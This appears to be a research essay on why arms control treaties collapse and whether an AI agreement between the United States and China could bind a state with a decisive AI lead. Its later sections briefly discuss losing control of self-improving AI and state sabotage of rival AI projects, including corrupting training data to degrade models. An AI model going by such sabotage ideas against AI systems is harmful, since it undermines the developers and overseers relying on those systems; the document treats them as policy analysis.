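Bargaining theory allows for exits by both rising and declining states, so an exit alone should not count as a success for the theory. But it expects declining states to leave early and rising ones late, and two cases fit that pattern. Japan, the declining state, gave notice while most of the new American ships were still unbuilt. The United States, the rising state, left the ABM Treaty ten years after its rival collapsed.

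The table below codes the six cases. "Stronger" and "weaker" refer to military forces at the time of the exit.

| Treaty | Direction of shift | Who left | Alleged violations | Outside states | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Toward the United States, as it began building up to its limits | Weaker party | Not a reason for the exit | Minor | No change of regime, but the treaty's opponents took over Japan's navy |
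| Versailles | Toward Germany, mainly because the Allies gave up their means of enforcement | Weaker party | Many, by Germany | The Soviet Union helped Germany evade | Hitler took office in 1933 |
| ABM | Toward the United States | Stronger party | None cited at the exit | North Korea and Iran | Bush took office in 2001 |
| INF | Little between the parties; toward China outside the treaty | Stronger party, after the weaker one evaded | A banned Russian missile | China | Trump took office in 2017 |
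| Open Skies | None that mattered to the treaty | Stronger party, then the weaker one | Russian limits on flights | Minor | Trump took office in 2017 |
| New START | Little between the parties; toward China outside the treaty | Neither; Russia suspended and the United States refused the last offer | Russia's refusal of inspections and data | China; Britain and France for Russia | Trump returned in 2025 |

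The next table applies the three tests to the main decisions. New START has two rows because Russia's suspension and the American refusal had different causes.

| Decision | Did a shift come first? | Did it change the gains from leaving? | Was it part of the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1934 | Yes, an expected one | Partly; Japan still had more to lose from a long race | Yes, along with national status |
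| Germany, 1935 | Partly; Allied troops had gone, but German industry had changed little | Yes, because punishment was less likely | Partly; Hitler mainly wanted a large army |
| United States, ABM, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States, INF, 2018–19 | Yes, in China's missiles | Slightly; ships and aircraft could carry similar weapons | Yes, along with Russia's violation |
| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | No | No | No |
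| Russia, New START, 2023 | No | No | No; Putin cited the war in Ukraine |
| United States, New START, 2026 | Yes, in China's arsenal | Partly; the offer covered only one year | Yes |

Of the seven decisions, only the ABM withdrawal clearly passes all three tests. Two fail completely, and whether the other four pass depends on how much weight the rival explanations deserve.

### Cheating without punishment

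Critics of arms control often say that treaties fail because one side cheats and the other lets it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States strictly follows its treaties and even gives up programmes that might violate their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore any limit that becomes inconvenient. Keith Payne adds in the foreword that American officials avoid acting on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. A treaty can then stay in force for years while restraining only the side that complies. On this view, hostile governments cheat because of their political goals, and would do so even if the balance of power did not change.

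The INF Treaty fits this account well, since Russia deployed the 9M729 missile during years of American complaints. The Treaty of Versailles fits less well, because it did not restrain the Allies or stop them from responding to German evasion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) nonetheless cites that evasion to argue that China would sign an AI agreement, cheat, and leave law-abiding countries restrained.

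The ABM Treaty is the clearest evidence against the cheating explanation. It survived the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the United States alleged no violation when it left twelve years after the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Japan also did not leave the Washington Naval Treaty because others had cheated.

A power shift can also give a state a motive to cheat. If Russia built the 9M729 because its neighbours were acquiring similar missiles, the power shift broke the treaty by leading Russia to violate it. The INF case therefore doesn't show whether cheating or the power shift explains the collapse.

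### The treaty's opponents take office

Domestic politics is another possible explanation, because military balances change slowly while policy can change after one election. Obama and Trump faced the same Russian missile, but only Trump left the INF Treaty. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, blames the decline of arms control on "unilateralists", who reject outside constraints on national power. It says they deliberately wore down the expertise and political support that arms control depends on, and rejects the idea that the end of the Cold War made the decline inevitable.

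The American record gives this some support. Republican presidents held office for about 13 of the 25 years between January 2001 and February 2026, but made all four decisions to leave one of these treaties or let it lapse. If each decision had been equally likely under either party, all four would have fallen under Republicans about 7 percent of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though, because Trump made three of the four decisions. Republican presidents had also signed three of the four treaties.

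Opponents of a treaty usually exist for decades before they win, so a domestic explanation has to account for the timing of their success. American supporters of missile defence had a sympathetic president in Reagan, but he only tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, whereas George W. Bush withdrew from it. A large part of the reason was that Russia, unlike the Soviet Union, could not have responded by building a bigger defence of its own.

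That comparison is the best evidence that power mattered separately from politics. It is imperfect because the attacks of September 2001 had also made it harder for Congress to oppose a president on defence. Still, the Democrats controlled the Senate when Bush gave notice, so Republican control of Congress can't be the explanation.

In Japan the two causes are harder to separate. American shipbuilding helped treaty opponents in the Japanese navy, but they had been gaining ground before it started and might have won without it.

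### Terms that no longer fit

A treaty can also stop being useful because its terms go out of date. Negotiators set limits on the weapons they know, and states then invest in others. Japan complained of this when it withdrew from the naval limits, and Hall gives it as one reason the limits broke down.

The best example, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), is not among the six cases. It gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, and several of its members later joined NATO, so a treaty built around two equal blocs made little sense. The parties signed an updated version in 1999, but it never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in 2023.

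Britain and the United States wanted to keep the naval ratio, and Russia wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, because the limits still restrained a country they worried about. So the terms had become bad for one party rather than obsolete, which is close to the power-shift explanation. The terms of the CFE Treaty did become obsolete, but that happened because an alliance collapsed and its members changed sides, which was an enormous shift in power.

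Open Skies is the exception. The United States had little need for the flights when it withdrew in 2020, but it already had excellent satellites when it signed in 1992. It joined mostly to benefit its allies and encourage openness with Russia, and by 2020 its government cared less about both.

### When relations break down

The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms control was impossible when it was needed and easy when it was not. On this view, states with hostile aims won't give up the weapons that serve those aims, and friendly states have little reason to ask each other to disarm. Payne and Dodge take up this argument, which implies that a treaty's end is mostly a symptom of hostility between its parties. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, similarly lists the long decline in relations between Washington and Moscow among the causes of the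 end of the "golden age" of arms control.

Russia's suspension of New START is strong evidence that arms control can break down without a shift in the nuclear balance, because it resulted from the war in Ukraine. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) describes a mechanism that would explain this. Governments want the shared benefits of arms control, but they also want to trade their cooperation for concessions in other disputes. Each side then worries that if it looks eager, the other will demand more. Weisiger thinks the temptation to bargain this way is stronger today because leaders no longer fear the consequences of failing to agree, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

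But bad relations don't always end treaties. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the war scare of 1983. It ended during one of the friendliest periods between Washington and Moscow, when Putin was helping the American campaign in Afghanistan. If hostility were the main cause, the treaty would have ended during the earlier crises.

The power-shift explanation fits the ABM Treaty best. It fits Open Skies and Russia's suspension of New START worst, because poor relations explain more in those cases. A shift in power contributed to the collapse of the Washington Naval Treaty. China's growing power contributed to the end of the INF Treaty and the refusal to keep New START's limits, along with Russian violations and an American president who disliked both treaties. The collapse of Versailles required both a German government determined to rearm and Allies who would not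 stop it.

Outside states mattered in three of the four American decisions. This fits Schofield's argument in *Arms Control Failure and the Balance of Power* (2000) that arms control is more useful when two powers dominate. When there are several, he argues, fear that a third power will intervene does more to restrain states. He also warns that a successful agreement can make war more likely by weakening that fear.

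### What six failures cannot show

People study these six treaties because each ended or lost a major party, which makes them a poor sample for finding out why treaties end.

Suppose that 80 of 100 treaties experience a large shift in power, and that shifts have no effect, so a fifth of each group collapses. That makes 16 collapses with a shift and 4 without. A historian who studied only these 20 failures would find that 80 percent followed a shift in power, and might mistakenly conclude that shifts cause collapse, because the study would leave out the 64 treaties that survived one.

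Now suppose that shifts do matter, and that 18 of the 80 treaties that went through a shift collapse, but only 2 of the other 20. The historian would find a shift in 90 percent of the failures, which looks much the same as before. But a shift now more than doubles the risk of collapse, from 10 percent to 22.5 percent. To tell the two cases apart, the historian would also have to count the treaties that survived.

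Governments that foresee a dangerous shift in power may never sign a treaty in the first place. Signed treaties would then be those whose parties expected a fairly stable balance or failed to see a change coming, so a list of them would understate the importance of power shifts. The dataset that accompanies Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* helps because it includes agreements that states proposed after 1945, whether or not they took effect.

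### Three treaties that lasted

#### Rush-Bagot

In the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the Great Lakes. By 1814 Britain had a ship with more than 100 guns on Lake Ontario, though rapids and waterfalls kept it from reaching the sea. In 1817 Richard Rush, the acting American secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes that ended the race. Each country could keep one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Either side could leave on six months' notice.

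The balance of power then shifted greatly. The United States grew from a minor naval power to the largest economy in the world, while Britain declined and Canada took over Britain's side of the agreement. If large shifts in power usually destroyed arms control agreements, this one would probably have ended by about 1900.

Neither side would have gained much by leaving. Warships on the lakes were useless anywhere else, both sides had shipyards nearby, and the agreement did not limit forts, canals or troops. After the mid-nineteenth century, the lakes also became less important to a war over Canada, because the United States was strong enough on land that it would probably have won with or without warships there.

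The Rush-Bagot Agreement came closest to ending because of a wartime border crisis, not a long-term shift in power. Confederate agents used Canada as a base for raids in 1864, and that November Washington gave notice that it would end the agreement. It withdrew the notice the following March, when the border was calmer and the Civil War was nearly over. Both parties exceeded the limits at times and tolerated violations. In 1843, for example, the United States launched an iron steamer several times larger than allowed. During the Second World War, the parties exchanged new diplomatic notes so that shipyards on the lakes could build warships for use at sea.

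#### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. It doesn't prohibit conventional weapons in orbit or ballistic missiles that pass through space. No party left in the treaty's first fifty years, even though the Soviet Union dissolved and China became a major space power during that time.

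This restraint meant giving up little military advantage. A bomb in orbit is usually over the wrong part of the Earth, is harder to control than a missile in a silo and offers little that a submarine doesn't. The Soviet Union came close to violating the ban with a system designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The United States chose not to call that a violation.

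The Outer Space Treaty may be getting harder to keep. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would break the treaty if Russia placed it in orbit. Russia denied it. The United States now relies on thousands of satellites, far more than Russia does, so a weapon that destroyed every country's satellites would hurt the United States most. If the American claim is right, Russia's choice about whether to put the weapon in orbit would be a much better test of the treaty than the previous half-century.

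#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, requires more. States such as West Germany and Japan gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, which they could have done within a few years. Both then became much richer, but North Korea was the only party to announce its withdrawal in the treaty's first fifty years. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, counts 191 states that have joined the treaty and nine states that now have nuclear weapons, up from five when the treaty was new. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

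Strong states worked hard to preserve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cameron quotes Hedley Bull's observation that it served the superpowers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". The United States protected West Germany and Japan with its nuclear weapons, which gave them much of the security a bomb would have provided. It also pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s to abandon nuclear projects. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Washington and Moscow persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons on their territory and join the treaty as non-nuclear states.

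The treaty adapted as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a stronger inspection agreement that states could accept. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. But the five recognised nuclear states kept their special position, so the strongest parties gave up little in these changes. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) examines the harder kind of adaptation, in which states decide what to concede to a rising state to reach an agreement. None of the three surviving treaties really had to adapt in this way.

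The Outer Space Treaty lasted because states gave up little by complying, and the same is mostly true of Rush-Bagot. The NPT depended more on enforcement and on the protection offered to allies, and would be more vulnerable if allies stopped trusting that protection. Adapting the treaties helped slightly. In terms of the earlier inequality, large shifts in power did little harm where they left the gain from breakout small, or where a strong state made the consequences of breakout severe.

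### Larger samples

Three hand-picked survivors are barely better evidence than six hand-picked failures, so studies that cover more treaties are useful. The most relevant is Lippert (2024), *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which gives 22 European agreements made since 1919 a success score between 0 and 1, based on how long they lasted and whether the parties went to war. Lippert then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure.

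One combination of conditions was associated with failure: rivalry between great powers, ceilings on national forces, no demilitarised zone, and no outside body with real authority to carry out the agreement. The four agreements that met these conditions were the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement, INF and CFE. Their average score was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for all 22 agreements.

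In Lippert's data, only three of the nine agreements with national ceilings fully succeeded, but ten of the thirteen without them did. The successes include conventions from the 1920s that demilitarised the Åland Islands in the Baltic and the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen, and both have outlasted the Soviet Union. Rivalry alone made less difference, since eight of the fifteen agreements between great-power rivals succeeded, as did five of the other seven.

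This is what one would expect if power shifts mattered. A national ceiling fixes a ratio between countries, which looks worse to one of them as their relative strength changes, whereas a ban on troops on an island doesn't become unfair when one side's economy doubles. Another possible explanation is that states demilitarise places they don't much want to fight over. The scoring also doesn't separate whether a treaty survived from whether peace did, and Lippert says the agreements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. His method coded the agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine as having identical conditions, but only the one on eastern Ukraine failed.

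A related study by Lippert and Jordan Becker, in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025), covers 29 agreements and asks when the stronger party accepts a loss of relative power at signing. They expected this when the stronger state saw its surroundings as safe and the military balance as unstable, and was struggling to pay for its lead. The theory got 23 of the 29 cases right, only one more than predicting "no loss" every time would have. The study is more useful for showing how rarely the stronger party accepts a loss, which happened in only seven cases.

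Researchers at Uppsala University have assembled a much larger collection, though the published analysis is thin. During a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by oversight. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and no new ones in the 2000s. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* concludes that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse, but counting the agreements of each kind doesn't show how long they lasted.

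Budlong's master's thesis found that agreements without verification tended to last longer. States often skip inspections when they ban something nobody wants, as they did for weapons in orbit, and such bans last because no state is tempted to break them. Agreements on valuable weapons need inspections and are more likely to fail anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that inspections cause treaties to fail.

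Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties from the United Nations' records on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Her chapter *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that the typical treaty has an end date and a withdrawal clause. She argues that states choose such terms rationally to protect themselves against an uncertain future. It was therefore normal for New START to expire after a fixed term, even if it was unusual that nothing replaced it.

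Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, study exit clauses and describe an "enforcement problem" when states have an incentive to defect from cooperation. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that long notice periods should discourage sudden opportunistic exits, but acknowledges that researchers know little about how these clauses work in practice. Randomly sampling treaties avoids the bias toward famous failures, but it doesn't show whether a clause restrained a rival once the balance of power had changed.

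A proper test would compare years rather than whole treaties, because a treaty that lasts two centuries will span several large shifts. Suppose treaties end in 1 percent of ordinary years and in 3 percent of the years just after a large shift. Most treaties would survive any given shift, as Rush-Bagot did, even though the shift would triple the yearly risk of ending. Lippert's 22 agreements could be a start, but he did not code how the military balance changed after signing, and he names this as a condition for later studies to add.

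## Whether an AI agreement could bind a state with a decisive lead

None of the treaties discussed so far had to bind a state that no other state could stop. The ABM Treaty came closest, because Russia could do little when the United States withdrew, but Russia could still have destroyed American cities with the missiles it already had. Some researchers think advanced AI could give one state an advantage that even nuclear weapons would not offset.

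A decisive lead is an advantage so large and lasting that no other state could prevent its holder from imposing its will. A lead of a few months is much less than that. If the state with the most capable AI (the leader) is seven months ahead of the next state (the follower), the follower will soon have systems as good as the leader's are today. The leader gains a permanent advantage only if it uses those months to do something the follower can't later undo, such as disabling the follower's weapons or speeding up its own research so much that the follower never catches up.

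*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two military advantages that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome its rivals' nuclear forces as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival, though subnuclear dominance might be enough against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

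### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put China six to nine months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but its figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public. Eight months was a large difference in ability, since CAISI's scores imply that the best American model it tested would succeed about 93 percent of the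 time on a task DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

Estimates of the percentage gap between Chinese and American AI performance vary widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a November index on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent.

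The size of a measured lead depends largely on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model and the best American one scored 97 and 100 percent on a mathematics contest, but 44 and 78 percent on a private programming test. The gap on an easy test shrinks as both models approach a perfect score, even if one is much better at hard problems.

The gap also looks wide in hacking, which is one of the more likely ways for a lead in AI to become a military advantage. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

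These comparisons use released models, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. It also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. By the same estimate, Chinese laboratories seem to make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

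The estimate also suggests that chips alone are a slow way to get a decisive lead. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months to the American lead. If that relation held, having 32 times China's computing power instead of 16 would add only another three months.

Cutting off distillation would widen the lead further. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says that testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as these measures and stricter American rules on renting chips take effect. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues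 that China couldn't keep up without American help.

### Whether AI research could widen the gap

A lead could grow much faster if AI did the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Neither claim shows how much AI sped up the research.

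Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier or harder to find, and each improvement also makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find more. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms and C the capability of the AI. Progress accelerates if

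(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new discoveries) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent increase. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4 percent and also raises capability by 0.5 percent. If a 1 percent rise in capability adds another 1 percent to discoveries, the total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. If the same rise in capability adds 1.4 percent, the total is 1.1 and the improvement accelerates.

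Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are uncertain.

A leader can benefit from its better models even below that threshold. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have been about eight points behind the best closed ones. With an eight-point lead, and with each side using only its own models, the leader's research would be about twice as productive as the follower's if each point raised productivity by 9 percent, and about three times as productive if each point raised it by 15 percent. The advantage is probably smaller, because Chinese programmers also use American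 models, often through resellers.

Other limits could slow this process. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments. This would slow both leader and follower, but a leader with 16 times as many chips would wait less. AI might also become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at designing weapons or running factories, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues treat separately. A lead on AI research tests would therefore not by itself let a state impose its will on anyone.

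Hendrycks and colleagues describe what might happen if AI took over AI research completely. Even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year, so a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at the old rate. If the follower reached the same stage seven months later and sped up just as much, the gap would still be seven months, but in the meantime the leader would have systems that were years ahead at today's rate of progress.

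Nobody has yet measured such a change. The gap has stayed near seven months as AI has taken over more of the work at American companies, but Chinese companies could learn from the American models for most of that time.

### The argument that the leader would leave

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to limit AI and that one of them then gained a decisive lead. A pessimist could argue as follows:

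1. A state stays in an agreement only while staying pays better than leaving.
2. When a state has a decisive lead, other states can't respond effectively if it leaves.
3. When others can't respond, leaving pays better than staying.
4. Therefore a state that gains a decisive lead will leave.

Attempts to control earlier weapons give some support to the argument that an AI agreement might not bind a state with a decisive lead. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to restrain it, and that states hesitate to give up anything that brings a critical advantage. They also think that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. A state with a decisive lead would have little reason to fear reprisal.

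In this argument, the follower can foresee all of that. It may refuse to sign, or sign and secretly break the limits while it can still catch up, or attack before the lead becomes decisive. This is the same commitment problem, and it could make an agreement fail even if the leader meant to keep it.

The earlier missile treaty example can show which assumptions the argument depends on. In that example, leaving was worth 10 a year until the other side responded, and restraint was worth 3 a year over eight years. The first two rows below compare an ordinary leader with one that nobody can respond to. Each later row changes one assumption about the second leader. All the numbers are invented.

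| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower can respond within a year | 10 × 1 = 10 | 24 | Stays |
| Nobody can ever respond | 10 × 8 = 80 | 24 | Leaves |
| Rivals' nuclear weapons reduce the advantage to 2.5 a year | 2.5 × 8 = 20 | 24 | Stays |
| The leader sees a 1 in 10 chance that its lead is decisive | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 | 24 | Stays |
| Foreign suppliers cut the leader off, ending its advantage after two years | 10 × 2 = 20 | 24 | Stays |
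| Leaving brings a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that costs 1,000 | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −28 | 24 | Stays |

The argument is valid, but small changes to its assumptions can reverse the result. In the fourth row, for instance, the leader leaves the agreement once it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 1 in 5.

### What might keep the leader in

The claim that states stay in a treaty only while it benefits them is almost true by definition if "benefits" covers everything a government values. If it covers only national power, the claim is often wrong. Japan left naval limits that gave it a better ratio than it could expect from a long arms race. This is a concern because a leading state might also leave an AI agreement for domestic reasons, well before its lead was decisive.

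Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to think other states might still be able to respond to the leading one. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AI as capable as humans would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways it might alter the balance, including sensors that reveal submarines, better tracking of mobile missile launchers, and effective missile defences.

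The leader would need these methods to work almost perfectly the first time. Destroying 99 percent of the warheads on Russia's strategic missiles would leave 16, and destroying 99 percent of China's stockpile would leave six. Few governments would accept either result, and none could rehearse the attack on the real targets. Hiding more missiles or adding decoys would also be cheaper for the follower than matching the leader's AI.

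But nuclear weapons deter invasion and bombing much better than they deter withdrawal from a treaty. China could hardly threaten nuclear war because an American company had trained a larger model. Its weapons would reduce what the United States could gain from a lead, but they would not give Beijing a believable way to punish withdrawal.

**A decisive lead** may be difficult to recognise until the leader has used it. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed by six months about a model that anyone could download and test, and the models that matter most would be secret. A leader unsure of its advantage has reason to be careful, since leaving the agreement too early would start a race it might not win. But the same uncertainty would frighten the follower, which might see a decisive lead where there was none and attack a leader that had no plan to leave.

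Foreign suppliers could in principle restrain a leading state, but their leverage depends on which state leads. Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on American chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the developer Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to some of them. If China took the lead, the United States could respond by withholding chips. The United States depends on Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits. Both are friendly to Washington, and Taiwan relies on it for protection, so neither is likely to enforce a treaty against it. A boycott would also take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working.

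**Unrestricted development may endanger the leader** as well as everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that if AI improves itself at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control of it is "highly likely and the default". A government that believed this would have little reason to want a race, even one it was sure to win. They note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent, because they would consider losing to a rival just as bad.

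A large lead weakens that excuse, since the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than many people expect. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up some chips would slow progress relatively little, and Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to copy. The article concludes that this strengthens the case for American regulation without a Chinese agreement.

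But slowing down alone would not protect the leader from the follower's mistakes. A follower seven months behind would reach the same dangerous stage seven months later, so the leader would still want it to accept limits. The United States had no comparable reason to keep limiting Russian missile defences in 2001. An AI leader may therefore still place a high value on mutual restraint even when its lead is large, provided its government takes the danger seriously. If the government thinks it can control its own systems and stop the follower by force, it no longer has this reason to stay in the agreement.

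These objections make the pessimistic conclusion much less certain. A leader could leave the agreement most safely if it could control its AI, neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and be sure that it could do both. No government is close to meeting these conditions. The follower's problem is harder to dismiss, because the follower has to decide what to do before it knows whether the leader will meet them.

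### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the follower to sabotage the leader's most threatening projects before they finish. They argue that fear of sabotage could stop any state from trying for a strategic monopoly, much as fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The attacks could escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on a rival's laboratories. It could then secretly use insiders to corrupt the training data or hackers to make a model turn out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and after that it could bomb the building. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

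Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks are so much easier to carry out than to defend against that the deterrent already exists. Satellites can spot large data centres, and a missile can destroy them. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. If this is right, the follower can respond to the leader's exit after all, and the leader may decide that leaving isn't worth it.

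"Superintelligence Strategy" expresses little faith in a voluntary halt to AI development. It says that a treaty without verification would be toothless, and that without the threat of force "treaties will be reneged". Yet the system it proposes also depends on agreements, including formal understandings not to fortify data centres. It compares these to the ABM Treaty, which the United States left once it wanted a wider missile defence. A leading state that learned how to protect its data centres would have the same reason to abandon an understanding about them.

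*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage risks military escalation, even if governments treat missile strikes as a last resort. Better monitoring and computer security, which AI may provide, could make secret sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile attack, which the article considers dangerously unstable. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and American leaders might doubt that China would go through with it.

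*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage may be the default, but says they are stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A growing lead threatens both conditions. The leader would have the best AI for finding and fixing flaws in its own software, while the follower's hacking tools would fall further behind. The cyber tests already show a similar gap, though they measured attack rather than defence. Sabotage would therefore become less effective as the follower needed it more, giving the follower a reason to act early, like a declining state in the bargaining models.

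Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert attacks partly because training a model is so unpredictable that the victim may blame an ordinary fault, which makes retaliation less likely. But a government that doesn't know it has been punished won't learn to stop, so the attack might delay one project without deterring the next. A company that keeps copies of its software elsewhere could also restart on other chips, so destroying one data centre might gain the follower months rather than years.

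*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three examples of sabotage: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant, and American attacks on North Korea's programme. In each case the attackers were stronger than their target or already at war with it. These examples show that sabotage is possible, but not that a weaker state would dare to use it against a stronger one in peacetime. Even strong states sometimes hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

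The threat of sabotage may still help enforce a treaty, especially while the leader is only months ahead. Inspections could show which data centres are running ordinary services, so that governments don't attack them by mistake. By itself, though, the threat gives the leader little reason to trust the follower, and it is likely to work least well against a leader with a nearly decisive advantage.

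### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It offered to give them up under an international agreement, but the Soviet Union refused, and the United States did not use its monopoly to force acceptance. The pessimistic argument is roughly right about how the Soviet Union behaved as the follower, but it explains the behaviour of the United States as the leader less well.

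American officials began with a March 1946 plan by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. An international authority would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and about a year to respond. The committee assumed that a determined state might break the agreement and tried to ensure it would gain little by doing so.

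Before Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, took it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, he added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. The changeover would happen in stages, and Baruch set no date for the last one.

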